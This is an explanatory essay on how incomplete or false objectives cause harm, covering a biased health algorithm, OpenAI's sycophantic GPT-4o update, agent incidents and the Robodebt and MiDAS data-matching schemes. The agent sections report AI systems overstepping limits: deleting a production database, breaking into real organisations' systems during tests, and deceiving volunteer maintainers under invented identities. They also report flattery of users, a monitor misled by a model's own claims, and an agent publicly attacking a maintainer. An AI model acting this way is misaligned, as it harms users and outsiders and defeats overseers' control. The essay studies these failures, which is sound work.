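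New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019 about the product, Impact Pro, which its subsidiary Optum sells. They asked the company to stop using it or show that it did not discriminate. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the regulators objected to its reliance on past spending because White patients had had greater access to care. The company replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost", Government Technology reported. The study had also found that the model predicted cost accurately, but that it was racially biased despite this accuracy.

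Researchers still build models that predict cost. *Predicting high-cost healthcare users* describes several that use Norwegian surveys and health registries, and proposes that they could help target preventive care. The gap between needing care and receiving it may be smaller in Norway's publicly funded system than in the United States. Accurate cost predictions cannot show whether it is, so anyone who wants to use the models to choose patients should first compare how ill different groups are at equal scores. That check need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for choosing the least biased outcome on 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, and reports that it worked.

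Cost is sometimes the right thing to predict. In 2024 the agency that runs Medicare used a cost-predicting score to adjust payments for at least 65 million Americans, according to *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*. The score helps set what an insurer receives for covering a patient, so that insurers have less reason to avoid the sick. An accurate forecast of spending is much closer to what the agency wants here. But when some patients have received too little care, a formula that reproduces past spending can perpetuate that neglect. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) proposes two algorithms that would make spending on minority patients fairer.

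### Rewarding approval: the GPT-4o update

The health-care algorithm only predicted its proxy, whereas developers train language models to produce answers that score highly. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training algorithm makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals can cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Developers must also decide how much weight each signal gets.

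In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered its users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is informative because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

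An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a reckless business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20 per cent of the total score, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, even though the honest answer still leads by 0.2 on the primary signal. Training would then push the model towards flattery in every conversation of this kind.

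OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and most of the results were good. Its standard evaluations of behaviour showed no serious problem, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

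The trial with users was a particularly weak safeguard against this fault. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers people prefer, and by how much they use the model. The new training used some of the same ratings to reward the model. A model trained to please people will do well on measures of whether they are pleased, so the good result added little evidence that the answers were good for them.

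The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the figures look good.

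OpenAI was frank about the testing but less conclusive about the cause. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that added the thumbs signal alone. It also did not estimate how many people took bad advice, although about 500 million were using ChatGPT each week.

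The case is also hard to classify. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. If the Model Spec is the specification, the update was an implementation error, because the trained model departed from it. If the specification is the combined reward that OpenAI used in training, the error was in the specification. Either way, the engineers needed to check which behaviour their rewards favoured in practice, because rereading the Model Spec would not have revealed the fault.

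### How raising a proxy can turn harmful

A proxy can be useful at first and harmful later. Flattery was presumably a smaller problem when user approval had less influence.

Suppose a program divides ten hours of a carer's week between *a* hours of tasks that the agency records, such as washing and medication, and *b* hours of unhurried company, which the agency doesn't record. The true value to the patient is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra hour of either kind helps less than the one before. The agency scores the program only on *a*.

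| Recorded tasks (*a*) | Company (*b*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first, the program helps the patient. Moving time from company to tasks changes the true value at a rate of 1/(2√*a*) − 1/(2√*b*) per hour, which is positive until *a* reaches 5 and negative afterwards. By *a* = 8, the agency's score has quadrupled and the patient is no better off than at the start. The last hour moved does the most damage because it removes the patient's only remaining company. An agency that tested the program only between *a* = 2 and *a* = 5 would have found that the score and the true value rose together.

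In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result of this kind. In their model, the state of the world consists of *L* attributes that a person cares about. The true value of a state is *U*, and a resource limit restricts the possible states to those where *C* ≤ 0. Both *U* and *C* are continuous and strictly increase with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound. The system receives a fixed proxy that depends on fewer than *L* attributes and strictly increases with each of those. It moves through possible states and eventually raises the proxy to its maximum, or without limit if it has none.

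The theorem says that two conditions are equivalent:

- For every number *u*, the set of possible states with a true value of at least *u* is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- For every *u*, every such proxy and every omitted attribute, if that attribute's floor is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings the true value down to *u* or below.

Compactness means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Three conditions, which resemble the carer example, are together enough to guarantee it. First, value and resource use are each sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. Second, increasing any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of the resource per unit. Third, as an attribute grows, the value gained per unit of resource never rises, and it shrinks towards zero.

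The main direction of the proof starts with all the possible states whose true value is at least *u*. If there are any, compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, the system can reduce that attribute a little further and use the resources to raise one that the proxy counts. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least *u*, so its true value must be less than *u*. A system that keeps raising the proxy must therefore end up in states worth less than *u*.

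In the carer example, *b* cannot go below zero, so the true value never falls below 3.16. The example shows benefit turning to harm, but not unlimited loss. Replacing the square roots with natural logarithms makes the loss unlimited, which suits a *b* that the patient cannot live without. The true value again peaks at *a* = 5, now at 3.22, but it falls to −2.30 when *b* is 0.01 and −4.61 when *b* is 0.001, and it keeps falling as *b* approaches zero.

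Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof assumes an idealised system that optimises its proxy completely. No care agency or chatbot does that, so we can't use the theorem to predict how much harm a real system will cause. But it does undermine the assumption that a system that is better at optimising a roughly right measure must serve people better.

An objective can also go wrong because it includes something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. For example, a courier robot might earn 1,000 points per delivery, with each round trip taking 1,000 minutes, so that working properly earns it about one point a minute. If its designers notice that every delivery begins at the depot and add 50 points for each minute spent there, the robot can earn the most by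 never leaving. The bonus is only a twentieth of the reward for a delivery, the same ratio as in the paper's example, but it is enough to stop deliveries altogether. This depends on the real goal being slow to reach again, which lets the small bonus add up to more over time.

### When an omission matters

An omission can be harmless, like the staircases missing from the mug robot's formula. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that an objective has a potentially dangerous defect if at least one of the actions that score highest on it is unacceptable to people. A score that is always double the true value has no such defect, because it ranks every action correctly.

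Whether there is a defect also depends on which actions are available. Suppose the agency's program may assign at most five hours to recorded tasks. It will choose *a* = 5, the best division for the patient, even though its objective ignores company. If the agency lifts the limit, the program will choose *a* = 10 with the same objective. Ignoring company becomes dangerous only when the program can assign more than five hours to recorded tasks.

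The cost-predicting health algorithm also did harm because of how it was used: the hospital relied on its scores to decide who received scarce help. Its failure to measure illness would have mattered much less if the hospital had used it only to forecast next year's budget. Even when a defective objective guides such decisions, it does not guarantee a harmful action, since other safeguards may block the action and a trained model may not pursue its training objective perfectly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore recommends validating a proxy under the choices and pressures it will face. A past correlation between the proxy and the real goal is limited evidence, because a system that searches for high scores may move into situations where the correlation no longer holds, and people may change their behaviour once they know the measure.

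Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to make an incomplete objective safer within their model. One is to prevent the system from changing anything the objective omits. If the carer has two unused hours, the program can assign them to recorded tasks without reducing the time spent keeping the patient company, so every gain in its score is a real gain for the patient. But designers would have to protect many things that they may not have thought of.

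The other is for people to revise the objective as circumstances change. At *a* = 2, an extra hour of recorded tasks is worth more than an extra hour of company, so the agency is right to reward tasks. At *a* = 5, the two are worth the same, and the agency should stop the program or change its objective. Revising the objective works only if the system moves slowly enough for people to notice and respond, and if it does not waste resources in the meantime. OpenAI noticed its mistake within days because many users were reacting to the model publicly and its staff were watching. Patients with low risk scores had no comparable way to show the hospital what the algorithm had missed, and the study that compared their illnesses appeared four years after the period it covered.

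## Incomplete or false instructions to AI agents

OpenAI's update changed how a chatbot answered, but users still decided what to do with the answers, whereas an AI agent carries out the next step itself. Much of the agent's specification also comes at the last moment, in a few sentences that nobody has tested the way engineers test a reward or a braking rule. These sentences usually omit limits that the writer took for granted, and sometimes contain false statements.

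### How an agent combines its instructions

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a program that carries out any action in the model's output, such as opening a file or sending a message, and appends the result to the text. The model then processes the longer text and produces the next action. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit.

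The text an agent works from comes from several sources. The model's developer supplies general rules, partly in writing and partly through training. The operator, the business or person who deploys the agent, adds instructions for a particular job, and the user makes a request. Tools return everything else, including web pages, error messages and other people's emails. Labels show where each part came from. Developers generally train models to put the developer's rules before the operator's and the operator's before the user's, and to treat what tools return as information rather than as instructions. But training only makes models likely to follow these priorities, so prompt injection can work, and an instruction may lose influence as the record of the agent's own actions fills up the text.

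A prompt can contain both a specification, such as "Find the customer's invoice," and an input that may be false, such as "You are working on a copy of the database." In Colledanchise's example, the request to go to Manhattan was an input to a car with a fixed program. For an AI agent, such a request also specifies the task, so an omission can be a specification error.

### Unstated scope and permission

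Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to clear the old files off a shared drive. The assistant has to work out the scope of the task (which files she means), what he is allowed to do with them, and on whose authority. He may be able to delete another department's contracts without having permission to do so. The manager mentioned none of this because she expected him to know it.

In the notation used earlier, her request specifies *D*(*x*) for only a few situations, and the agent has to fill in the others. When it fills one in badly, the operator can blame the model for missing something obvious, and the developer can blame the request for not mentioning it. Both may be right, since either a fuller request or a better model would have prevented the harm.

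*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 incidents from two public repositories. In 261 of them, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. The counts cover only reported incidents, so they don't measure how often this happens. The category is also broad. It includes 170 incidents involving systems with little autonomy, such as an image editor that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

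Stating a limit doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep to it. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. The instructions covered the situation, so this was an implementation error.

### Harmless requests that led to unsafe actions

Incident reports cannot show how easily an agent goes too far, because nobody reports the requests that go well. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead searched for harmless requests that would lead computer-use agents to do harm. These agents operate ordinary desktop software much as a person would.

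One study defines an unintended behaviour as an unsafe one that departs from what the user wanted and arises from harmless instructions in a harmless environment, without anyone manipulating the agent. The agent must also work towards the harmful result. Clicking Delete while aiming for Save is an ordinary mistake, which more capable models should make less often. In one of the study's examples, a user wanted an account with restricted access to a computer, but the agent changed the login settings for the whole machine, which weakened its security.

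The researchers started with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer work. A language model proposed harms that could plausibly occur during each task and reworded the request slightly to make them more likely, for instance by leaving out a constraint. Other models scored the results, and the researchers discarded unrealistic rewordings and direct requests for the harm. This left 361 "seeds", each pairing a possible harm with a reworded request. They then ran agents on these requests. If an agent did no harm, a model analyzed the attempt and reworded the request again, for up to ten rounds.

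| Agent | Seeds that led to harm, operating-system tasks | Seeds that led to harm, tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% of 109 | 60.8% of 194 |
| Operator | 81.6% of 136 | 67.8% of 171 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% of 60 | 86.7% of 60 |

These results are for requests reworded by GPT-5. The automatic judge rated the harm as high or critical in about 9 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the agent and the type of task. The researchers tested Opus on a smaller sample and did not filter its tasks in the same way, so its higher rates do not show that it is less safe than the other two agents.

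The rates are also a poor guide to how often agents do harm in everyday use, because the researchers searched for rewordings that led to harm and stopped when they found one. Between 69 and 86 per cent of the successful searches needed more than one rewording. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks on which the agent had done no harm in five runs of the original request. This filter can miss tasks on which the agent sometimes does harm without any rewording. An agent that does harm in one run out of ten will get through five runs without harm 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). In ten further runs, it will do harm at least once 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even if the rewording has no effect.

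The rewording probably did have an effect, though. The researchers took 117 successful requests that people had verified and ran each one three times on each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35 and 54 per cent of the requests led to harm at least once. If each run had had a one-in-ten chance of causing harm, the figure would have been about 27 per cent.

The automatic judge also overcounted harms, as researchers confirmed only 79.5 per cent of those they checked. On 30 particularly severe operating-system seeds, Opus's harm rate fell from 93 to 57 per cent after people reviewed the results. A rate of 57 per cent is still a serious problem for an agent with access to someone's files.

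Vague requests to clean something up led agents to delete too much. More generally, the agents did not reliably preserve data, limit changes to the relevant part of the system or use the least access necessary. Jones and colleagues argue that users cannot be expected to list every such constraint, because the point of using ordinary language is to be able to speak simply. If so, better-written requests will help only up to a point, and agents need cautious defaults for whatever the request leaves out.

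### Anthropic's evaluations

The requests in that study were incomplete but true. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave agents prompts that also contained a false statement, and in seven runs an agent gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

All seven were capture-the-flag exercises, cybersecurity tests in which the agent has to retrieve secret information from a target machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the environment. The prompts also set no limits on where the agent could look. As is usual in these tests, Anthropic had left out the safeguards that block hacking in its public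 products.

Anthropic began checking its records after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

Anthropic published a second report on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In it, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which involved one run. The company's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for an outside investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The company found no other incident as severe.

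| Model | Runs | How its written reasoning described the targets | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Part of the exercise | Tried to abandon the task, could not, and continued until it reached its usage limit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Real, and in some runs also part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Simulated, after it briefly considered that they might be real | Continued until the session timed out |
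| Internal research model | 1 | Simulated at first, then real | Stopped |

In July, Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 runs the most serious. The agent had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of production data. In one run it also deleted a user's account. By September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. That model had published harmful software, which ran on 15 outside systems, and had then used one security company's credentials to enter that company's database.

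### Did the false statement cause the harm?

Anthropic first explained the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The models had been told in their prompts that they were offline, so they treated whatever they could reach as part of the exercise. The company called this arguably reasonable.

This explains the first step. Such exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing website alone would not have shown that the prompt was wrong. Even so, Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated. That shows only that the incidents required the connection. Changing the prompt to mention the connection would also have made it true, but the agents could still have reached the real systems.

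Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of three transcripts with altered evidence to find out what difference the information made. This is a weaker version of the rerun test from the first section, because each replay started with a record of the agent's earlier actions, which could itself make the agent more likely to continue.

For Opus 4.7, the prompt's false statement about the internet explains very little after the first step. The missing statement about permission mattered more. When the researchers paused the run and asked, the model said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it had authorisation. In unaltered replays it acted against the company's system 69 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent when it was given extra evidence that the business was real. A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced this to 23 per cent,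 nearly all of it reading rather than more intrusive action, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

Mythos 5 responded differently. When it was about to commit to its plan, evidence of a real system raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays with or without that evidence. Only an explicit line stating that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

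The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real at only three points, or 1 per cent of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the researchers asked only the fresh copies whether the evidence was real. Even without being asked, however, the original described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72 per cent of cases.

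Gently correcting the input did not remove the harm, which suggests an implementation error as well as a false input. Anthropic calls the faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It now says its July claims about what the models believed, which it based on what they wrote, were too strong. The same caution applies to claims that the models disbelieved what they wrote, because the researchers found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

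The internal research model was the most encouraging case in the July report because it stopped when it recognised that its target was a real company. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It always stopped when they added a statement to its reasoning that the target was real. The original result may have been luck, and it only weakly supports Anthropic's earlier suggestion that more advanced models respond better.

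The prompts also didn't say what to do if the task became impossible. The internal model's target shut down automatically partway through the run, and the model went looking for it elsewhere. When the researchers replayed the run from that point with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty, it did so within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. The model's written reasoning never described its surroundings as a simulation, so Anthropic's explanation from July fits this case poorly. The pension agency left a similar gap when it made a rule for stopping payments but none for restarting them.

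Reminding an agent of its limits can help, but the effect can fade within a few turns. When the researchers told Mythos 5, immediately before its next action, to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped 90 per cent of the time. That fell to 40 per cent when three of its own turns separated the reminder from the action. An operator who states the limits only at the start of a run lasting ten hours or more cannot assume the agent will follow them as reliably at the end.

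Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that had no solution within the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models took such actions only when their reasoning correctly described the environment as simulated. The program running the exercise also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the difference between the models is more informative than the rates themselves.

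A false premise can also mislead a system meant to catch the error. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because it accepted the model's written claims that nothing was real. With those claims removed, the program flagged about half of the actions.

### The AI Security Institute's runs

In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of seven models on cybersecurity challenges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore acted this way in 9 of its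 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the most serious case, between 25 and 28 July, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. According to the technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its task. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and contacted them under invented identities. When somebody publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. A maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

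Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive people, but AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid manipulating people or to stay off the open internet either. The legal news service Out-Law quotes the technical report as confirming that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI explains that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well, so it relied on the models to behave well without them.

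Faults in some prompts also made the challenge appear impossible within its intended scope. AISI thinks this probably encouraged agents to go outside that scope, as the broken targets did in Anthropic's tests. But agents also did so when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty prompts cannot fully explain the behavior. AISI's analysis so far is mixed on how far Mythos 5 treated the maintainers as real people.

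Outside observers disagree about where the fault lies. Willison was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, likewise says in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI going rogue obscures the decisions of the people who set up the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, pointed out that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes even though the developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent it.

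Mitchell is right that AISI's choices made the incident possible, but they do not fully explain it. The agent's task was to solve a simulated challenge, yet it deceived an uninvolved volunteer. AISI seems to accept both points. It is tightening its network controls, and it says containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, five months before AISI's incident, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent because AI had generated it. The agent was running outside any safety test and was built on OpenClaw, software that lets people run their own agents. According to Wang and colleagues, after the rejection the agent searched for information about Shambaugh and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

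The agent's task was to contribute code, and Shambaugh rejected its contribution, as maintainers often do. A false premise about a simulation cannot explain why the agent then attacked his reputation. A human programmer would know that a request to submit code does not authorise such an attack. The attack was well outside the agent's task, but it required only the ability to search the web and publish text, which an operator might reasonably grant to an agent that writes software.

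An AI agent can attack someone publicly without being ordered to, and the cause depends partly on the agent's configuration file. OpenClaw operators can write standing instructions in plain text, including a description of the character the agent should adopt, and the agent reads them along with its task. If an operator writes that the agent should hold strong opinions and never back down, a public quarrel is foreseeable, even if the operator only wanted a lively assistant. That would be a specification error. If the file only asks for useful code, the failure lies more in what the model did where the instructions gave no guidance.

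The setting also affects how quickly people can stop an agent. AISI's staff shut down all their runs within an hour of the first alert, because they controlled the machines. Shambaugh had no control over the agent or its instructions, and by the time he could object, the accusation was public.

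## False or misused records about people

Government agencies have accused hundreds of thousands of people by comparing two sets of records and concluding from a difference between them that a person owed money, had committed fraud or had moved abroad. The programs they used were far simpler than the AI agent that published an accusation against Scott Shambaugh, and many of the records they compared were accurate.

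### How a mismatch becomes a debt

In data matching, an agency first links entries in two databases that belong to the same person, using details such as name, date of birth, address and national insurance number. A program then compares something both databases cover, such as income or place of residence. If the entries seem to disagree, a rule determines what to conclude, for instance that the person earned more than she declared. The agency then sends a bill, opens a fraud case or stops a payment based on that conclusion.

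An error at any of these steps can harm someone. The program can link the records of two different people, or one of the records can be false, like the register entry that wrongly listed Margaret Hale as dead. The conclusion can also be wrong when the link is right and both records are true, because offices collect records for different purposes. A tax office may need to know only what a person earned in a year, while a benefit agency needs to know what she earned in a particular fortnight. A mismatch alone does not show whether either record is wrong, which one it is, or whether anyone lied.

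A false record can be corrected, but if a record is true and doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it, the agency must find a better record or change its rule. One way to tell these problems apart is to ask whether the office that collected the record would want to amend it. The register office would amend Mrs Hale's entry, but an airline would leave a passenger's booking unchanged even if the passenger stayed at home with flu. Acting on the false entry is an input error, while a rule that treats every booking as a journey is a specification error.

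### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme later known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. A program compared the income a person had declared while on benefits with the tax office's record of what each employer had paid them. If the two differed, the person had to go online and explain why.

According to the official inquiry's report, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, the program averaged the employer's figure if the person did not reply, failed to explain the difference or agreed with the figure. It divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period, which was often the employment period given by the employer. A person could therefore trigger a false debt by truthfully confirming her annual earnings.

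Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. The program spreads her earnings over the whole year.

| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight out of work | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 | $26,000 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 | $26,000 |
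| Benefit due on actual income | $0 | $500 | $6,500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $50 | $50 | $1,300 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $500 | $6,500 |

The department paid her what she was due. But the program uses her averaged income, which would entitle her to only 500 − ½ × (1,000 − 100) = $50 for each fortnight out of work, so it calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. Applying the average consistently would also credit her with $50 for each fortnight in work, reducing the debt to $5,200.

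Averaging does not always produce a debt. In this example, the benefit is $500 for incomes up to $100, falls in a straight line to zero at $1,100, and stays at zero above that. Averaging gives the right total for the year if all of a person's fortnightly incomes fall within the same one of these three ranges. For example, a person on benefits throughout whose income alternates between $400 and $800 is due $350 and then $150. Someone who earns a steady $600 is due the same $500 total over two fortnights.

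Averaging causes errors when a person's fortnightly incomes fall on both sides of a bend in the graph of benefit against income. Around the bend at $1,100, averaging makes the benefit due look too small, which creates a false debt. Around the one at $100, it makes the benefit look too large. A woman who earned $200 in half the fortnights and nothing in the rest, and claimed all year, would appear to have been underpaid by $650. The Conversation calls this a case of Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages and curves, and says Robodebt should therefore have produced credits as well as debts. It suggests that a line of code may have made the program ignore the credits.

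People who moved between well-paid work and no work were the most likely to receive a false debt, and unemployment benefits exist largely for such people. According to ANU Reporter, the social security researcher Peter Whiteford analysed the government's data and found that almost no recipients who worked had completely stable earnings. Many also received benefits for only part of a year. Australian governments had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, so irregular earnings were an intended result of the benefit system.

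Correct employment dates would have prevented the debt in the invented case, because $26,000 spread over the 13 fortnights worked is $2,000 each. They would not have helped a casual worker whose hours varied within the same job, because even an accurate total from her employer would not show what she earned in any one fortnight.

In the rerun test from the first section, the debt disappears if the testers supply the woman's payslips, which suggests that the input was incomplete. But the fault was mainly in the specification. The program followed the rule the department had chosen for people whose payslips it did not have, and the department could expect many people not to have payslips from years earlier.

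### The scale of Robodebt and the inquiry's findings

Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). That is an average of about $4,070 each. The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them by deducting money from later benefits, taking tax refunds and collecting from bank accounts.

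The debts behind these totals were unlawful, but not all were entirely false. The court's categories include people who still owed money after the department recalculated their debts properly, in some cases at least as much as it had already collected. But according to The Conversation, the government conceded in 2020 that about 470,000 of some 567,000 averaged debts, or 83 per cent, were false.

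A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023 that the department's use of averaging gave inaccurate results and was unlawful. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese repeated those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, however, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it claimed that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. The Commission found that claim to be false. The lawyers' advice could not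 prevent harm when officials left it out of the document ministers used to make their decision.

Later warnings did not stop the scheme either. A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for debts. The Commission concluded that it had become apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, but the government continued it for almost three more years.

### Compensation for Robodebt

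In 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt it had based wholly or partly on averaging. A settlement approved the following year added $112 million. That sum included legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Some supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which here meant that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million. Of this, $475 million is for compensation, including $35 million for the company that funded the litigation. The rest covers legal and distribution costs.

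Anyone the government collected a false debt from can claim a fixed $1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who really owed at least as much as they paid, can claim $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a false debt materially contributed to the death.

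According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people have registered, and the scheme's total cost to the government is more than $2.4 billion. The court expects the last individual payments by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after Robodebt ended.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of fraud when their records did not agree. In October 2013, it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The $44 million system was meant partly to replace more than 400 workers, about a third of the agency's staff, according to Charette's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*.

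The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023) explains that when the agency received conflicting information about an important fact, MiDAS could mark the claim to stop payment. The program then opened an issue that could establish an overpayment and a fraud penalty, and sent the claimant a questionnaire. The agency was describing ordinary claims during the pandemic, so the details may have differed in 2013. People who sued over the earlier decisions said that claimants had ten days to reply and that missing the deadline led to an automatic finding of fraud, according to a federal appeals court's summary of their account in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). Charette adds that the wording of the notices made it easy to admit to fraud by accident.

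Fraud requires intent, so an overpayment alone does not prove it. Two records can disagree because an employer mistyped a date or a claimant misunderstood a form, and a claimant may not answer a questionnaire because it never reached her. Even with perfect data, a rule that treats a mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire as proof of lying would accuse honest people.

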